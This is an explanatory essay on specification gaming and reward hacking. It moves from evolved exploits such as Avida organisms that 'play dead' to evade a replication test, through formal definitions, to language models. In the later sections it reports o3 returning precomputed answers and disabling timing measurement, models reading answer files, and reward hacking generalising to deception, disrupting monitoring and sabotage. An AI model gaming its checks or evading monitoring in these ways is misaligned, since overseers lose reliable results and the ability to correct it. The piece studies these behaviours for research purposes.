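The standard definition of creativity requires originality and effectiveness. Whether it offers another way to separate legitimate solutions from exploits depends on what the solution has to be effective at.

If the fitness function is the standard, every exploit is effective, because a high score is part of what makes it an exploit. Any new exploit then counts as creative. For example, Christian Gagné and colleagues evolved a lens system that was twice as good as designs that an earlier study had identified as probably optimal. It met every formal requirement and was a brilliant invention by its score, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick.

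If effectiveness is judged by the designer's purpose, the giant lens is original but not effective, so it is not creative. This standard is closer to what people usually want from an engineer. But the definition then cannot help judge doubtful cases, because someone has to decide whether a solution serves its purpose before calling it creative.

Lehman and colleagues do not apply any one of these standards consistently. They point out that people often call lawyers creative for finding loopholes, which suggests that an exploit can be creative too, but they reserve the word "legitimate" for solutions that respect the experimenter's intent. These positions are compatible if creativity and legitimacy are separate questions. The GenProg program that passed a sorting test by returning an empty list may deserve some credit for ingenuity, but it was not a legitimate solution because it did not sort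 anything.

The problem does not arise in the same way in nature. Lehman and colleagues trace natural evolution's creativity to the need to reproduce. A wing or a poison gland is effective if it helps its owner leave descendants, and no designer hoped for something else. In an engineering project, a design can score well without serving its purpose, though sometimes there is independent evidence that it does both. Peter Bentley evolved table designs by rewarding features such as a flat top, stability under a load and low weight. One of the tables was built and stayed in use for nearly two decades.

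### The same result for another purpose

Krakovna and colleagues say that whether an exploit counts as a legitimate solution can depend on the purpose of the work. A loophole may be a good sign to researchers who use Atari games to test whether a learning algorithm can find high-scoring strategies, but it is no use to someone who wants a robot to stack bricks.

In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved software to control the brakes that stop planes landing on an aircraft carrier. An incoming plane catches a cable, and the software adjusts the pressure on the cable's two drums. The aim was to stop the plane quickly but smoothly, without putting too much stress on the plane, the cable or the pilot. Feldt expected this to take many generations, but the program produced nearly perfect solutions almost at once, even for heavy bombers.

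Lehman and colleagues explain that the simulator could not store very large forces, so values that were too large rolled over to zero, like a car's mileage counter after its last digit. Some of the evolved controllers, which would have been disastrous on a real carrier, braked so violently that the simulator sometimes recorded no force, and therefore no stress on the pilot.

The same run was a successful test of the simulator because it exposed a fault that gentler braking might never have triggered. Lehman and colleagues say the experiment led to ideas about using evolution to test software and clarify what a system should do. *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases* (Feldt, 1999) proposes evolving programs at the start of a project to learn which inputs are difficult, what different requirements would cost and which goals conflict. The final product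 need not include the evolved programs. Feldt used data from a pilot experiment to question the requirements and decide which mattered most.

Even a program's failures can be useful for some purposes. In *Generating Diverse Software Versions with Genetic Programming*, Feldt evolved 80 controllers for an aircraft-braking system and ran them on 10,000 test cases. The idea was that several programs can be more reliable together than alone if they fail on different cases. The controllers failed in different ways, although the best ones differed less.

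Marc Schoenauer and colleagues had a similar experience in the search for oil. Geologists set off a small explosion, record the echoes and try to map how fast sound travels through the rock underground. One way to score a proposed map is to simulate the sound waves and compare the simulated echoes with the recorded ones. A method called Semblance, which is about ten times faster, processes the recorded echoes using the map and checks whether the reflections line up horizontally, as they should if the map is correct.

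The team first tried Semblance on artificial data, for which they knew the correct map. Schoenauer and Sebag call the results "disastrous" in *Using Domain Knowledge in Evolutionary System Identification*. Some of the evolved maps made no geological sense, with slow layers between very fast ones, yet they scored better than the correct map. Some incorrect maps make the reflections line up, just as a correct map does.

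Here an exploit could be identified objectively, because the fitness function is faulty if a wrong answer scores better than the known right one. This check requires knowing the right answer in advance, which nobody does in a real search for oil.

Mansanne, Carrère and colleagues, including Schoenauer, titled their 1999 paper on this work *Evolutionary Algorithms as Fitness Function Debuggers*, but according to Schoenauer and Sebag, the team found the fault while trying to solve the geological problem. They fixed it by alternating the two scores, using Semblance for five to ten generations and then the slower method for two to five, which eliminated the nonsensical results. The best maps then had an average error of about 12%, and less than 5% over three quarters of the area.

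## Whether "gaming" requires intent

A solution that the designer rejects is usually called "specification gaming". In everyday speech, a person who games a system understands what the rules are for and deliberately gets round them. An evolved program has no such understanding, so either "gaming" implies less here than it does in everyday speech, or it is the wrong word for evolution. A good test case is a population of digital organisms that seemed to play dead whenever an experimenter checked on them.

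### The organisms that played dead

Charles Ofria of Michigan State University studies evolution with Avida, software that hosts large populations of small self-copying programs. According to the science magazine Discover (2005), Avida gives the programs numbers, and those that do something useful with them, such as adding two together, reproduce faster.

Lehman and colleagues describe research in which Ofria wanted to know how organisms evolve to cope with a high mutation rate. An organism can benefit from performing tasks, which speeds up its copying, or from becoming robust, so that mutations harm it less. To study robustness alone, Ofria tried to block every mutation that sped up copying. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused and measured the mutant's replication rate in an isolated test environment. It deleted mutants that copied themselves faster than their parents and left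 the rest in the population.

Replication rates held steady for a while and then, to Ofria's confusion, began to rise. He found that the test environment gave every mutant the same input numbers. Some organisms had evolved code that reacted to those numbers by stopping. Lehman and colleagues write that these organisms stopped copying themselves, while Discover reports that they stopped processing numbers. Either way, they passed the test and then ran at full speed in the main population, where the inputs were random.

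No organism had to plan this. One possible route starts with a mutation that makes an organism stop when it meets a particular number. That number rarely comes up in the main population, so the mutation does little harm there. In the test, the mutant does not copy itself and appears dead, but it passes because Ofria's rule removed only mutants that were faster than their parents. Its descendants could then pick up any mutation that sped up their copying without being removed, because the test would never show the increase.

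Ofria's first fix was to draw the test inputs from the same random distribution as the ordinary ones. This helped, but replication rates still rose, because organisms evolved that performed the rewarded tasks only some of the time. An organism that always performed a new task would fail the test, and one that never performed it would gain nothing, but one that performed it half the time had a 50% chance of passing and then still copied itself faster on average than its parent.

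This is an advantage because a mutant faces the test once, while faster copying helps in every generation. Suppose the test halves a mutant's chance of survival, and its line then gains 20% on its parent's line each generation. If no later mutation triggers the test again, the mutant's line is ahead on average after four generations, since 0.5 × 1.2⁴ is about 1.04.

Tracking replication rates along each line of descent finally solved the problem. The system eliminated, in real time, any organism that would otherwise have out-replicated its ancestors. Because the line's whole record counted, an organism had little to gain from appearing slow in a single test.

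Ofria told Discover that the organisms had tricked him, and he described them as thinking, "Let's play dead." His description is understandable because the organisms behaved differently when tested, and when he blocked one way around the test, another appeared.

### Definitions that look at the outcome

Krakovna and colleagues define specification gaming by its outcome, so the only intent that matters is the designer's. Krakovna explicitly applies the term to evolutionary algorithms that game their fitness function and to reinforcement learning systems that hack their reward. She limits it to behaviour that is clearly a hack, not solutions that are merely poor.

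Ofria's organisms fit this definition well. His specification required that no mutant copy itself faster than its parent in the test environment, and the organisms literally met that requirement. He intended to stop the population's copying from ever speeding up, but it sped up anyway.

The formal version comes from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, who count an evolved circuit among their opening examples. Instead of generating a signal of its own, the circuit picked up radio signals from nearby computers. Their definition replaces the designer's intent with a second score, the true reward, and compares it with the proxy reward that the designer actually uses. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and J(π) is the total reward that policy π can expect. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ for which

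J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

In words, some change of policy raises the proxy score and lowers the true one.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values all three equally, so the true reward is one point per room cleaned. If the proxy gives a point only for the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms on the proxy (1 to 0) but lower on the true reward (1 to 2). If the proxy gives a point each for the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable. A higher proxy score then means that the robot has cleaned at least one more of those two rooms, and skipping the kitchen loses at most one point, so the true reward cannot fall.

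That safety no longer holds if the robot may act at random. For example, one policy might clean only the attic, and only half the time, while another always cleans only the kitchen. The proxy scores the first policy higher, 0.5 to 0, but the owner prefers the second, 1 to 0.5.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens very generally. Over the set of all stationary policies, whose action probabilities depend only on the current state, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score. The same holds when the set is restricted to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies. But over a finite set of policies, at least two of which behave differently, every true reward has an unhackable proxy that neither gives every policy the same score nor ranks them all in the same order as the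 true reward.

The finite case is closer to Ofria's, because there are only finitely many Avida programs of a given length. The match is still loose, because Skalse and colleagues study a single decision-maker in a finite environment, not a competing population. The theorem also guarantees only that some safe proxy exists, and an experimenter still has to find it. Ofria's first two tests were clearly hackable. Suppose the proxy is the number of descendants that the whole set-up allows an organism, and the true score is 1 if the organism copies no faster than its ancestors and 0 otherwise. Playing dead then raises the proxy and lowers the true score.

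This strict definition can mislead. It counts a pair as hackable even if the only conflict involves behaviour that no search is likely to find, and Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy does not guarantee hacking. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the requirement for an unhackable proxy too restrictive and raises another difficulty. If someone rewarded the opposite of what they wanted, better scores would mean worse results, but few people would call that reward hacking, because the reward was never a reasonable stand-in for the goal. Ofria's test was a reasonable stand-in and worked for a while.

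### Whether something rewarded the behaviour

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, uses "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" more narrowly, only for behaviour that an objective actually scored highly. The boat in CoastRunners qualifies because circling in the lagoon earned more reward during training. Evolutionary exploits qualify too, because the fitness function gives them high scores.

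In a contrasting case from Byrnes, a user asks a chatbot to debug some code, and it deletes a failing test instead. The chatbot is no longer in training, so it receives no reward for this. The user did not want the test deleted and would not rate the result highly. Deleting a test is not debugging, so it does not satisfy even the literal request. If the user had added "Don't cheat", deleting the test would have been the opposite of what the specification said. Byrnes would call this lying and cheating, or use some other term that does not imply a reward.

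Ofria's organisms meet Byrnes's definition of an exploit, since playing dead kept them in the population. But suppose Ofria had moved them to a new experiment with no test, where the old test numbers sometimes appeared among the inputs. The organisms would still play dead at those numbers, although nothing rewarded it. By Byrnes's definition, this would no longer be an exploit, only a leftover habit.

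Someone replying to Byrnes in the same discussion counters that a model can game any score, including one used only to evaluate a finished model. Suppose someone builds a practice environment for a friend's model and writes a score for it, and the model scores highly by doing something the builder never wanted. It would be odd if the builder had to find out whether the friend had used the score for training before calling this specification gaming. The person replying concedes that ordinary requests are doubtful cases, because it is unclear what the score would be when nobody is running an evaluation.

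The reply is more convincing about how to label behaviour, and Byrnes is more convincing about how to explain it. Any score can be used to identify behaviour that scores well in the wrong way, but a score can explain why the behaviour exists only if it influenced training or copying. In evolution, the same score can do both, because it rates each candidate and determines whether the program copies it.

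*Confusion around the term reward hacking* gives the two ideas separate names. Misspecified-reward exploitation happens when a training process reinforces behaviour that scores highly but that the developers would have preferred not to reward. Examining the model alone isn't enough to diagnose it, because it also depends on the reward that trained the model and the reward the developers wanted. Task gaming happens when a model cheats on a task described to it in words, and it can be diagnosed without knowing how the model was trained.

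Flawed training rewards and gaming of tasks often occur together, as when training rewards a model for tampering with tests. But training can also reinforce flattery, or overuse of the word "genuinely", without any cheating. Models have also learned to game tasks without flawed rewards, from reading documents about reward hacking and even from training in which every outcome was labelled correctly. Sound training might also make a model so persistent that it cheats when a task is too hard, though this is still speculative.

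By this division, playing dead was misspecified-reward exploitation. It could not have been task gaming, because nobody described a task to the organisms in words. The same holds for the other evolved exploits, including Sims's falling towers and GenProg's empty list.

### Understanding a rule and getting round it

On a stricter view, gaming requires a mind. A person who games a rule knows what its author meant and chooses another reading because it suits them better. Psychologists have studied this in children, who are good at it. *Loopholes, a Window into Value Alignment and the Learning of Meaning* (Bridgers, Schulz and Ullman, 2021) gives the example of a mother who tells her daughter that she does not want to see anything on the floor when she comes back. The daughter piles all the toys on the bed and can go on playing.

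A survey of 260 parents covered 425 children aged 3 to 18. Parents reported that 60% of the children used loopholes or had done so before. On average, this began between the ages of five and six and was most frequent at seven or eight. One child, told to do some reading, read a single sentence. Another, told to stop jumping on "that couch", moved to a different couch.

In a second study, 55 adults read stories in which a child obeyed a parent, disobeyed or used a loophole. They expected the child to get into less trouble for using a loophole than for disobeying, by about 0.65 points on a scale from 0 to 3, and they thought the parent would find the loophole funnier. A pilot with 20 children aged four to ten gave a similar result for trouble. One child explained that the girl in the story was "doing what her mom said but not exactly what her mom meant".

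Later studies with more participants support this. Across four studies with 733 participants, *Learning Loopholes* finds that children expect others to use loopholes more when the child's goals conflict with the parent's. According to Scientific American's *Let Kids Be 'Little Lawyers'*, four-year-olds expected a child to get in as much trouble for using a loophole as for disobeying, while children aged five to eight understood both what the parent wanted and how the child had got round it. Another article by the same group, also titled *Loopholes*, reports that adults expect loopholes most when goals conflict and openly refusing would have bad consequences.

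Bridgers and colleagues argue that using a loophole takes several abilities at once. The listener has to see more than one meaning in a request and know which one the speaker intended. The listener also has to notice that the intended meaning conflicts with their own goals, and weigh the cost of refusing. In a companion paper, Bridgers, Glassman and colleagues (2021), in *Loopholes*, propose a model in which a listener who dislikes the intended meaning searches through the others and weights each one by its usefulness. Roughly, for a request u and a possible meaning m,

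weight(m) ∝ P(m | u) × usefulness(m)

Suppose a father tells his child to put the tablet down. The child is 95% sure he means "stop using it" and thinks there is a 5% chance he means "place it on the table". If placing it on the table and continuing to watch is 40 times as useful to the child as stopping, multiplying probability by usefulness gives a weight of 0.95 for stopping and 2 for the loophole, so the loophole has the higher weight.

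Ofria's organisms could not have made this calculation. Their input was a set of numbers, not a request, so they had no meanings to compare and no intended meaning to avoid. They only responded differently to some numbers than to others. Bridgers, Glassman and colleagues similarly say that a machine that achieves the wrong goal is not wilfully misunderstanding it, just as a collapsing bridge is not lazy.

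Language models complicate that comparison. In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes (2025)*, researchers gave models goals that conflicted with a user's request. In one test, a model told to keep as many pencils as possible was asked for "some" pencils. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B decided to give one. The explanation in its output was that "some" usually implies a small, unspecified number, so giving one would satisfy the request while giving up the fewest pencils. Unlike anything in Avida, this output includes the ambiguity, the model's assigned goal and the trade-off between that goal and the request.

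### Who the gamer could be

Someone might still say that evolution games a test even if no organism understands the test. What does the gaming could then be selection itself, a lineage or a single organism.

In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), the philosopher Elliott Sober draws a useful distinction between selection *of* and selection *for*. His example is a child's toy full of balls of different sizes, with layers of holes that get smaller towards the bottom. When someone shakes the toy, only the smallest balls reach the bottom, and these happen to be green. There is selection *of* green balls but selection *for* small size, because balls get through the holes by being small.

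Ofria's first round selected for stopping at certain numbers while copying quickly elsewhere, and his second selected for performing tasks only some of the time. More abstractly, both could be said to select for looking slow in the test and being fast outside it, since that property helped organisms survive in each round. But neither round selected for defying Ofria's wishes. His wishes affected the organisms only through the code he wrote, so defying them was a side effect of selection for other properties, like the greenness of the balls.

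Daniel Dennett's intentional stance makes it easier to attribute goals to an organism. Taking this stance means treating something as a rational agent, working out what it should believe and want, and predicting that it will act accordingly. People do this with chess computers, and Dennett considers the attribution justified if it predicts behaviour well. Ofria's remark about playing dead is an example of the stance. An organism that wanted to reproduce and feared the test would look for a new way around it once the old one was blocked, and new ways did appear.

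The prediction holds for the population but not for each organism. An organism whose code stopped when given the old test numbers could not switch to a random strategy when Ofria changed the inputs, because its code changed only by mutation. The random strategy spread because organisms that had it left more descendants. Ordinary mutations are made without information about the problem, although some recent systems use a language model to write them.

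That points towards the lineage. *Mind Everywhere*, which defends a generous view of goals in biology, follows William James in defining intelligence as the ability to reach a goal by different means, and holds that its lower forms need only persistence and plasticity. Ofria's population showed both over the two rounds, since its copying kept speeding up by different means. But even on this view, the goal would be faster copying. Nothing in the population represented the rule's purpose, so the population could not have set out to get round it.

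In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), the philosopher Samir Okasha distinguishes between calling evolved organisms agents and calling natural selection an agent, often named Mother Nature. He thinks calling an organism an agent can be justified if its traits work together towards a single goal, such as reproduction. He is more sceptical of calling selection an agent, partly because it does not always make a population better adapted. By his standard, one could reasonably say that an Avida organism stopped in order to survive, since its stopping and its fast copying both served its reproduction. That still does not make it a gamer in the psychological sense, because having a goal of its own is only one part of using a loophole.

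In *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, Bourrat and Barron (2026) point out that explanations in terms of goals can be shorter than algorithmic ones, require less computation and suggest hypotheses, but warn that they risk leaving something out. For example, "They tricked me" is a quick summary of Ofria's first round, but it omits the fixed input numbers, which he had to discover before he could change the test.

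"Specification gaming" is therefore a reasonable name for what happened in Avida, provided that it describes how a result relates to a specification and a designer's intent. Used this way, the term does not imply that anyone meant to exploit the specification. Words such as "cheat", "trick" and "deceive" are harder to justify because they describe what someone was trying to do.

### What changes when a model knows

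With language models, researchers can investigate intent by experiment. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes its tests of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. Its program found and returned the correct answer that the scoring system had already computed, and disabled a step needed to measure the running time.

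The researchers then asked o3 whether its plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" all ten times. On some other tasks, o3 reliably answered that its hacks were what the user wanted. METR contrasts o3 with the CoastRunners player, which had no general knowledge of boats or races and could not have known it was hacking anything.

An answer given afterwards does not prove that the model had the user's intention in mind while it was working. People, too, sometimes recognise a mistake only when someone points it out. METR obtained better evidence from the reasoning that o3 wrote before acting. OpenAI ran METR's automatic classifier on 2,752 earlier queries and shared the 15 highest-scoring pieces of reasoning, along with 10 random ones. METR's reviewers confirmed that the flagged pieces contained reasoning about reward hacking.

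METR also tried telling o3 not to do it. The task was to speed up a program that fine-tunes a language model, and the researchers ran each version of the prompt 20 times, counting how often o3's first response described a plan to hack. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reproduces the results:

| Addition to the prompt | Runs with a plan to hack |
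|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the task's designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The work will support Alzheimer's research, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

With only 20 runs per prompt, the gap between 70% and 80% is just two runs, so these differences could easily be chance. But the instructions clearly did not stop the hacking. They also make Byrnes's objection concrete, since a model that hacks after being told not to is not following even the letter of its instructions. It does satisfy the scoring code, so whether this is specification gaming depends on whether the specification includes the prompt or only the score.

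Intent can also be present without an exploit. In a set of tasks based on coding contests, models often wrote code to read the answers as if they were stored somewhere within reach, but there were none to read. METR counted these attempts as reward hacking but acknowledged that this was debatable. Under a definition based on outcomes, the models gamed nothing, because their attempts could not raise the score. Ofria's case is the reverse, since the organisms got around the test without intending to.

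In another task, models used operations that the instructions had forbidden, and often scored very highly. METR left that task out of one of its counts because the models might have broken the rule to get a better score or might have forgotten it. This ambiguity doesn't arise with Avida organisms, because they have no knowledge of the rules to forget.

More recent evidence is mixed. Rogero describes a July 2026 study in which OpenAI and Apollo Research trained o3 on different assumptions about what users, developers and the grading program preferred. When human instructions conflicted with the grader, o3 favoured the grader, increasingly so as training progressed. But another 2026 study, by Kunvar Thaman, found that 72% of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit rationale, which Thaman took to suggest that models often present exploits as legitimate problem-solving. A model that takes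 a shortcut because it misunderstands what the user wants needs a different remedy from one that recognises the shortcut is not allowed.

Anthropic research published in November 2025 suggests that such differences matter beyond the task itself. According to Rogero, Anthropic found that a model that learned to reward hack in training became much more likely to deceive, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. Telling the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting, worked better. The model could still learn to hack, but it was then following instructions, and the hacking led to less of the other misbehaviour.

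Ofria could change the inputs, the rule or the measurement, but he could not have told the organisms that playing dead was allowed, because they could not represent permission. A language model can learn different things from the same exploit depending on the accompanying instructions. To do so, it must connect its behaviour with what somebody asked for, but it does not need human-like intentions.

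Researchers still understand little about why inoculation prompting works, and Anthropic recommends it only as one safeguard among several. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that common interventions can hide the wider misbehaviour without removing it, so it reappears when something in the context triggers it.

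## Whether the designer made an error

If nothing in an evolutionary algorithm intends to get round a rule, the natural one to blame is the person who wrote the rule. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) take this view of reinforcement learning in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, objecting that the terms "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" "implicitly and unfairly blame the agent for correctly optimizing a flawed utility function".

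The same argument applies to evolution. A search program is built to copy the candidates that score best, and Sims's program did so when it copied the falling towers. It could not have matched Sims's wishes any better, because it had no access to them. Sims knew what he wanted and controlled the score, so if anyone made a mistake, he did. The repairs support this conclusion. Sims changed the start of the test and Ofria changed his test several times, but neither had to fix the rule that copies high scorers.

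One reply is that a program need not take its score so literally. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a written reward as evidence of what the designer wants. A designer usually writes a reward that works in the situations they have in mind. Suppose a robot's reward favours short routes, and the designer has only thought about grass and gravel. If the robot follows that reward literally, it will take the short route through a swamp. A robot built on the paper's method considers which goals could have led the designer to write that reward. Crossing a swamp would be very bad under some of those goals, so the robot goes around it.

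So "it did what it was told" describes only one possible choice about how to build the program. A person made that choice too, so the reply may only move the mistake from whoever wrote the score to whoever wrote the algorithm. The method also may not have helped Sims, because it assumes that the reward works in the situations the designer had in mind, and his towers fell over in the test he had designed.

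### From misspecification to error

According to the argument, the fault lies in the specification, but this does not establish that anyone did something wrong. A misspecification is a designer error only if the designer could reasonably have been expected to avoid it. Without that condition, almost every designer would count as having made an error, since Skalse and colleagues proved that very few scores are completely safe stand-ins for a different goal.

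Whether a designer can reasonably avoid a flaw depends on how hard it is to find. A designer can find some flaws on paper by imagining a bad outcome and working out its score. Others show up in a short trial run. The rest may appear only after a search has tried thousands of candidates, and in those cases running the search is the easiest way to find them.

Whether skipping a check is an error also depends on the stakes. As a rough rule, it is an error if the effort of checking would have been less than the chance of finding a flaw multiplied by the damage the flaw could do. A researcher evolving simulated jumpers can reasonably skip a day of analysis, run the program and inspect the result, because a bad result wastes only some computer time. Skipping that analysis would be negligent if the winning controller went straight into a car.

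### Knowledge too obvious to write down

William Punch worked with physicists who wanted to find new low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, similar to the buckyball, a hollow cage of 60 atoms. The physicists' well-tested model of the forces between carbon atoms supplied the fitness function. Lehman and colleagues report that evolution found arrangements with very low energy by putting all the atoms at the same point in space. The irritated physicists asked why the algorithm had violated the laws of physics, and Punch's team asked why the physics model had not covered that case.

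A textbook formula shows how a good model can fail like this. The Buckingham potential gives the energy of two atoms at a distance r as

E(r) = A·e^(−Br) − C/r⁶

where A, B and C are positive numbers fitted to the type of atom. The first term is repulsion and the second is attraction. At the distances real atoms keep from each other, the formula can be accurate. But as r shrinks to zero, the repulsion levels off at A while the attraction grows without limit, so two atoms in the same place have infinitely low energy. People who use the formula only for realistic arrangements may never notice.

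The physicists and programmers in the carbon dispute each had part of the knowledge needed to prevent the problem. The physicists knew that two atoms cannot occupy the same position, but may not have realised that a search would try putting them there. The programmers knew that an evolutionary search tries strange candidates, but did not know where the energy model stopped being reliable. Either group could have asked the other, so the error, if there was one, was their failure to consult each other.

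The second round is harder to excuse. The physicists patched the model to prevent atoms from coinciding, and the next run produced excellent energies by breaking another physical law. By then, everyone knew that the model was unreliable outside its usual range, and a patch for one arrangement was unlikely to be enough. The physicists then ended the collaboration. Punch co-wrote the published account, which does not include the physicists' version.

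The lens more than 20 metres thick is a simpler case. Nobody specified a maximum thickness, probably because every optical engineer knows that a lens has to fit inside something. But a designer could have found this gap without predicting any particular exploit, by listing every quantity the program could change and working out a sensible range for each.

The geological case involved more specialised knowledge. Schoenauer's team was delighted with its high scores on Semblance, a standard criterion in geology, until an expert looked at the underground maps. They showed chaotic piles of many-sided rocks, which the expert said "cannot be thought as a solution by anyone having even the smallest experience" with seismic data.

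A criterion like this can work well for years if geologists apply it only to maps that already look reasonable to them, because their judgement excludes nonsensical maps before the formula is used. An evolutionary algorithm proposes maps without that judgement, so the formula has to rule out far more of them. On this reading, the team's mistake was to assume that a measure that worked well for experts would also work without them. The mistake was fairly forgivable, because they tested the method on artificial data before anyone drilled for oil.

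Lehman and colleagues conclude from all three cases that fitness functions often leave out experts' implicit knowledge, because the experts never thought of the absurd solutions it would exclude. They add that such results can lead people to state their knowledge more explicitly. That is useful, but it also makes blame harder to assign, since the exploit may be what reveals the missing rule.

### Allowing for hindsight

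Lehman and colleagues ask for some leeway because readers already know how these stories end, which creates hindsight bias. They also argue that experimenters are generally well placed to report their own surprise.

The plea for leeway is fair, but an experimenter's surprise has limited value as a defense. It is good evidence that they did not foresee the result, but it doesn't show whether they should have, since someone who skipped an obvious check would be just as surprised. Many of the people asking for leeway also wrote the fitness functions.

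Researchers could test foreseeability without hindsight by giving the original specification to engineers who do not know what happened and allowing them an hour to list the easiest ways to get a high score. Sims could have been expected to think of a tall body that falls over if most of them suggested it, but not if none did.

What a designer should expect also changes as stories of earlier exploits spread. By the time Krcah bred creatures to jump, anyone who knew about Sims's towers had reason to worry about tall bodies. Krcah's second exploit, in which a pole flipped over to lift its foot, was much less obvious. Lehman and colleagues say that digital evolution probably surprises researchers most often by selecting for something other than what they intended. A designer who knows this can expect that an exploit may appear, even though not every exploit is predictable. The avoidable error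 is then often trusting the winners' scores without first looking at the winners.

### How often experts get objectives wrong

We cannot use anecdotes to estimate how common designer error is, because people rarely tell stories about fitness functions that worked. The best available figures come from reinforcement learning, where writing a reward function is much like writing a fitness function.

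Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on training self-driving cars, mostly from leading conferences and journals, and examined 10 closely. For nine of these, they could compare the reward for an imaginary trip that ends in a crash halfway to the destination with the reward for staying parked. Almost anyone would prefer to stay parked, but in seven of the nine, the crash earned the higher reward.

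A designer can easily write a reward that ranks crashing above staying parked. Suppose the reward gives one point per kilometre and deducts three for a collision. On a ten-kilometre trip, a car that crashes halfway earns 5 − 3 = 2 points, while a parked car earns none. Raising the penalty to ten points ranks the parked car higher, but a car that crashes once every ten kilometres still scores the same as a parked one.

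Knox and colleagues therefore also calculated the crash rate above which each of the nine rewards would score a parked car higher than a moving one. Even under the strictest reward, that rate was 2,000 times their estimate for a legally drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. One of the nine came from a racing video game, which they do not hold to real-world standards.

Knox and colleagues found that 13 of the 19 papers rewarded particular ways of driving as well as good outcomes, a practice called reward shaping. Some rewards encouraged the car to stay near the centre of its lane or penalised changing lanes, even though a good driver sometimes has to swerve. Shaping can speed up learning, and a mild crash penalty might have a similar purpose, since a beginner that loses too much for crashing may learn never to move. But a designer can avoid this by starting with a better driver or raising the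 penalty gradually. None of the eight closely examined papers that used shaping explicitly separated it from the true goal.

These flaws count as errors by the pencil-and-paper standard because a designer can compare the two trips without a training run. The figures describe research projects, mostly simulated, and don't measure how often real cars crash.

All eight research teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had used trial and error. They wrote a reward, trained a car, looked at how it drove and adjusted the reward. For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 other practitioners and found that 92% had used trial and error for their most recent reward. They then watched 30 people design rewards this way. These participants counted as experts because they had research experience or had passed an in-depth course,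 but most were PhD students and seven were undergraduates.

Each participant had an hour to train an agent on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's goal was to be not hungry for as many of its 200 steps as possible. It could eat only when it was not thirsty, and it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. The participants had to choose four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

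Participants could have used a perfect reward that gave one point whenever the agent was not hungry and zero otherwise. All the available learning algorithms could learn from it. Yet 97% of participants added extra guidance, and 53% submitted a reward whose highest-scoring strategy was wrong for at least one placement of the food and water.

One participant chose these values:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
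|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −1 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry | −0.35 | 1 |

The numbers make it best to stand at the water and drink forever, even though they look like a sensible ranking of how good each state is. Suppose the food is nine steps away and the agent is lucky enough to arrive and eat for ten steps before it gets thirsty. It earns about 2.7 points on the way and 10 while eating, then loses 9 on the walk back, for a total of about 3.7. Staying at the water for those 28 steps would have earned it about 4.8, even if it had been thirsty a tenth of the time.

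According to Booth and colleagues, faulty rewards came mainly from judging how good each state was by itself. Most participants (83%) did this, while only 30% talked about how rewards would add up over time. Trial and error caused another problem. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easier layouts, 15 had passed over an earlier reward that did much better with at least one standard learning algorithm.

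The study covers only one toy problem and gave participants only an hour. But the task was far simpler than driving, and a correct answer was achievable, so most of these failures count as errors. Booth and colleagues also take the results as support for inverse reward design, since many of the rewards were correct only in the easiest layouts.

Those findings, from 2021 and 2023, concern rewards that people wrote by hand. Language models can now write and revise rewards, but someone still has to judge the results. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares several such systems on established robotics benchmarks. On one for humanoid robots, 9 of 67 trained controllers earned more than 75% of the official reward, and human raters judged all nine unnatural. The robots flailed when they were supposed to walk or crawl. To check that the official reward was at fault, the researchers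 scripted two absurd controllers, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place, and both scored about as well as the nine trained ones.

The study had only two raters, both of whom were also authors. Across all the benchmarks, their ratings agreed well on whether a robot had completed its task (a correlation of 0.83) but less well on whether it had done so naturally (0.54). It is hard to blame a designer for leaving out a requirement that two careful observers would apply differently. For the humanoids, though, the raters hardly differed, with 70 of 73 naturalness ratings being zero.

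### When a language model writes the mutations

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, uses a language model instead of random mutation. The user supplies a written description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluation function. The model rewrites programs, the function scores the new versions, and the best ones go back to the model for further changes.

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, used AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve improved on the best known results for several of them, but the researchers also saw what they call a "cheating phenomenon". One cause was that the evaluator checked a condition at a limited number of points when it had to hold everywhere. For example, suppose a function must never be negative, and the evaluator checks it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. The function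 −sin²(10πx) passes because it is zero at every point checked, but it falls to −1 halfway between them.

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) studied 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. One of them reported that the system had invented its own type of list and redefined what its length meant. AlphaEvolve cannot edit the evaluation function, but if the evaluator relies on a list's reported length, a program can return a special kind of list that reports a false one. Copying the items into an ordinary list before counting them would probably block this trick.

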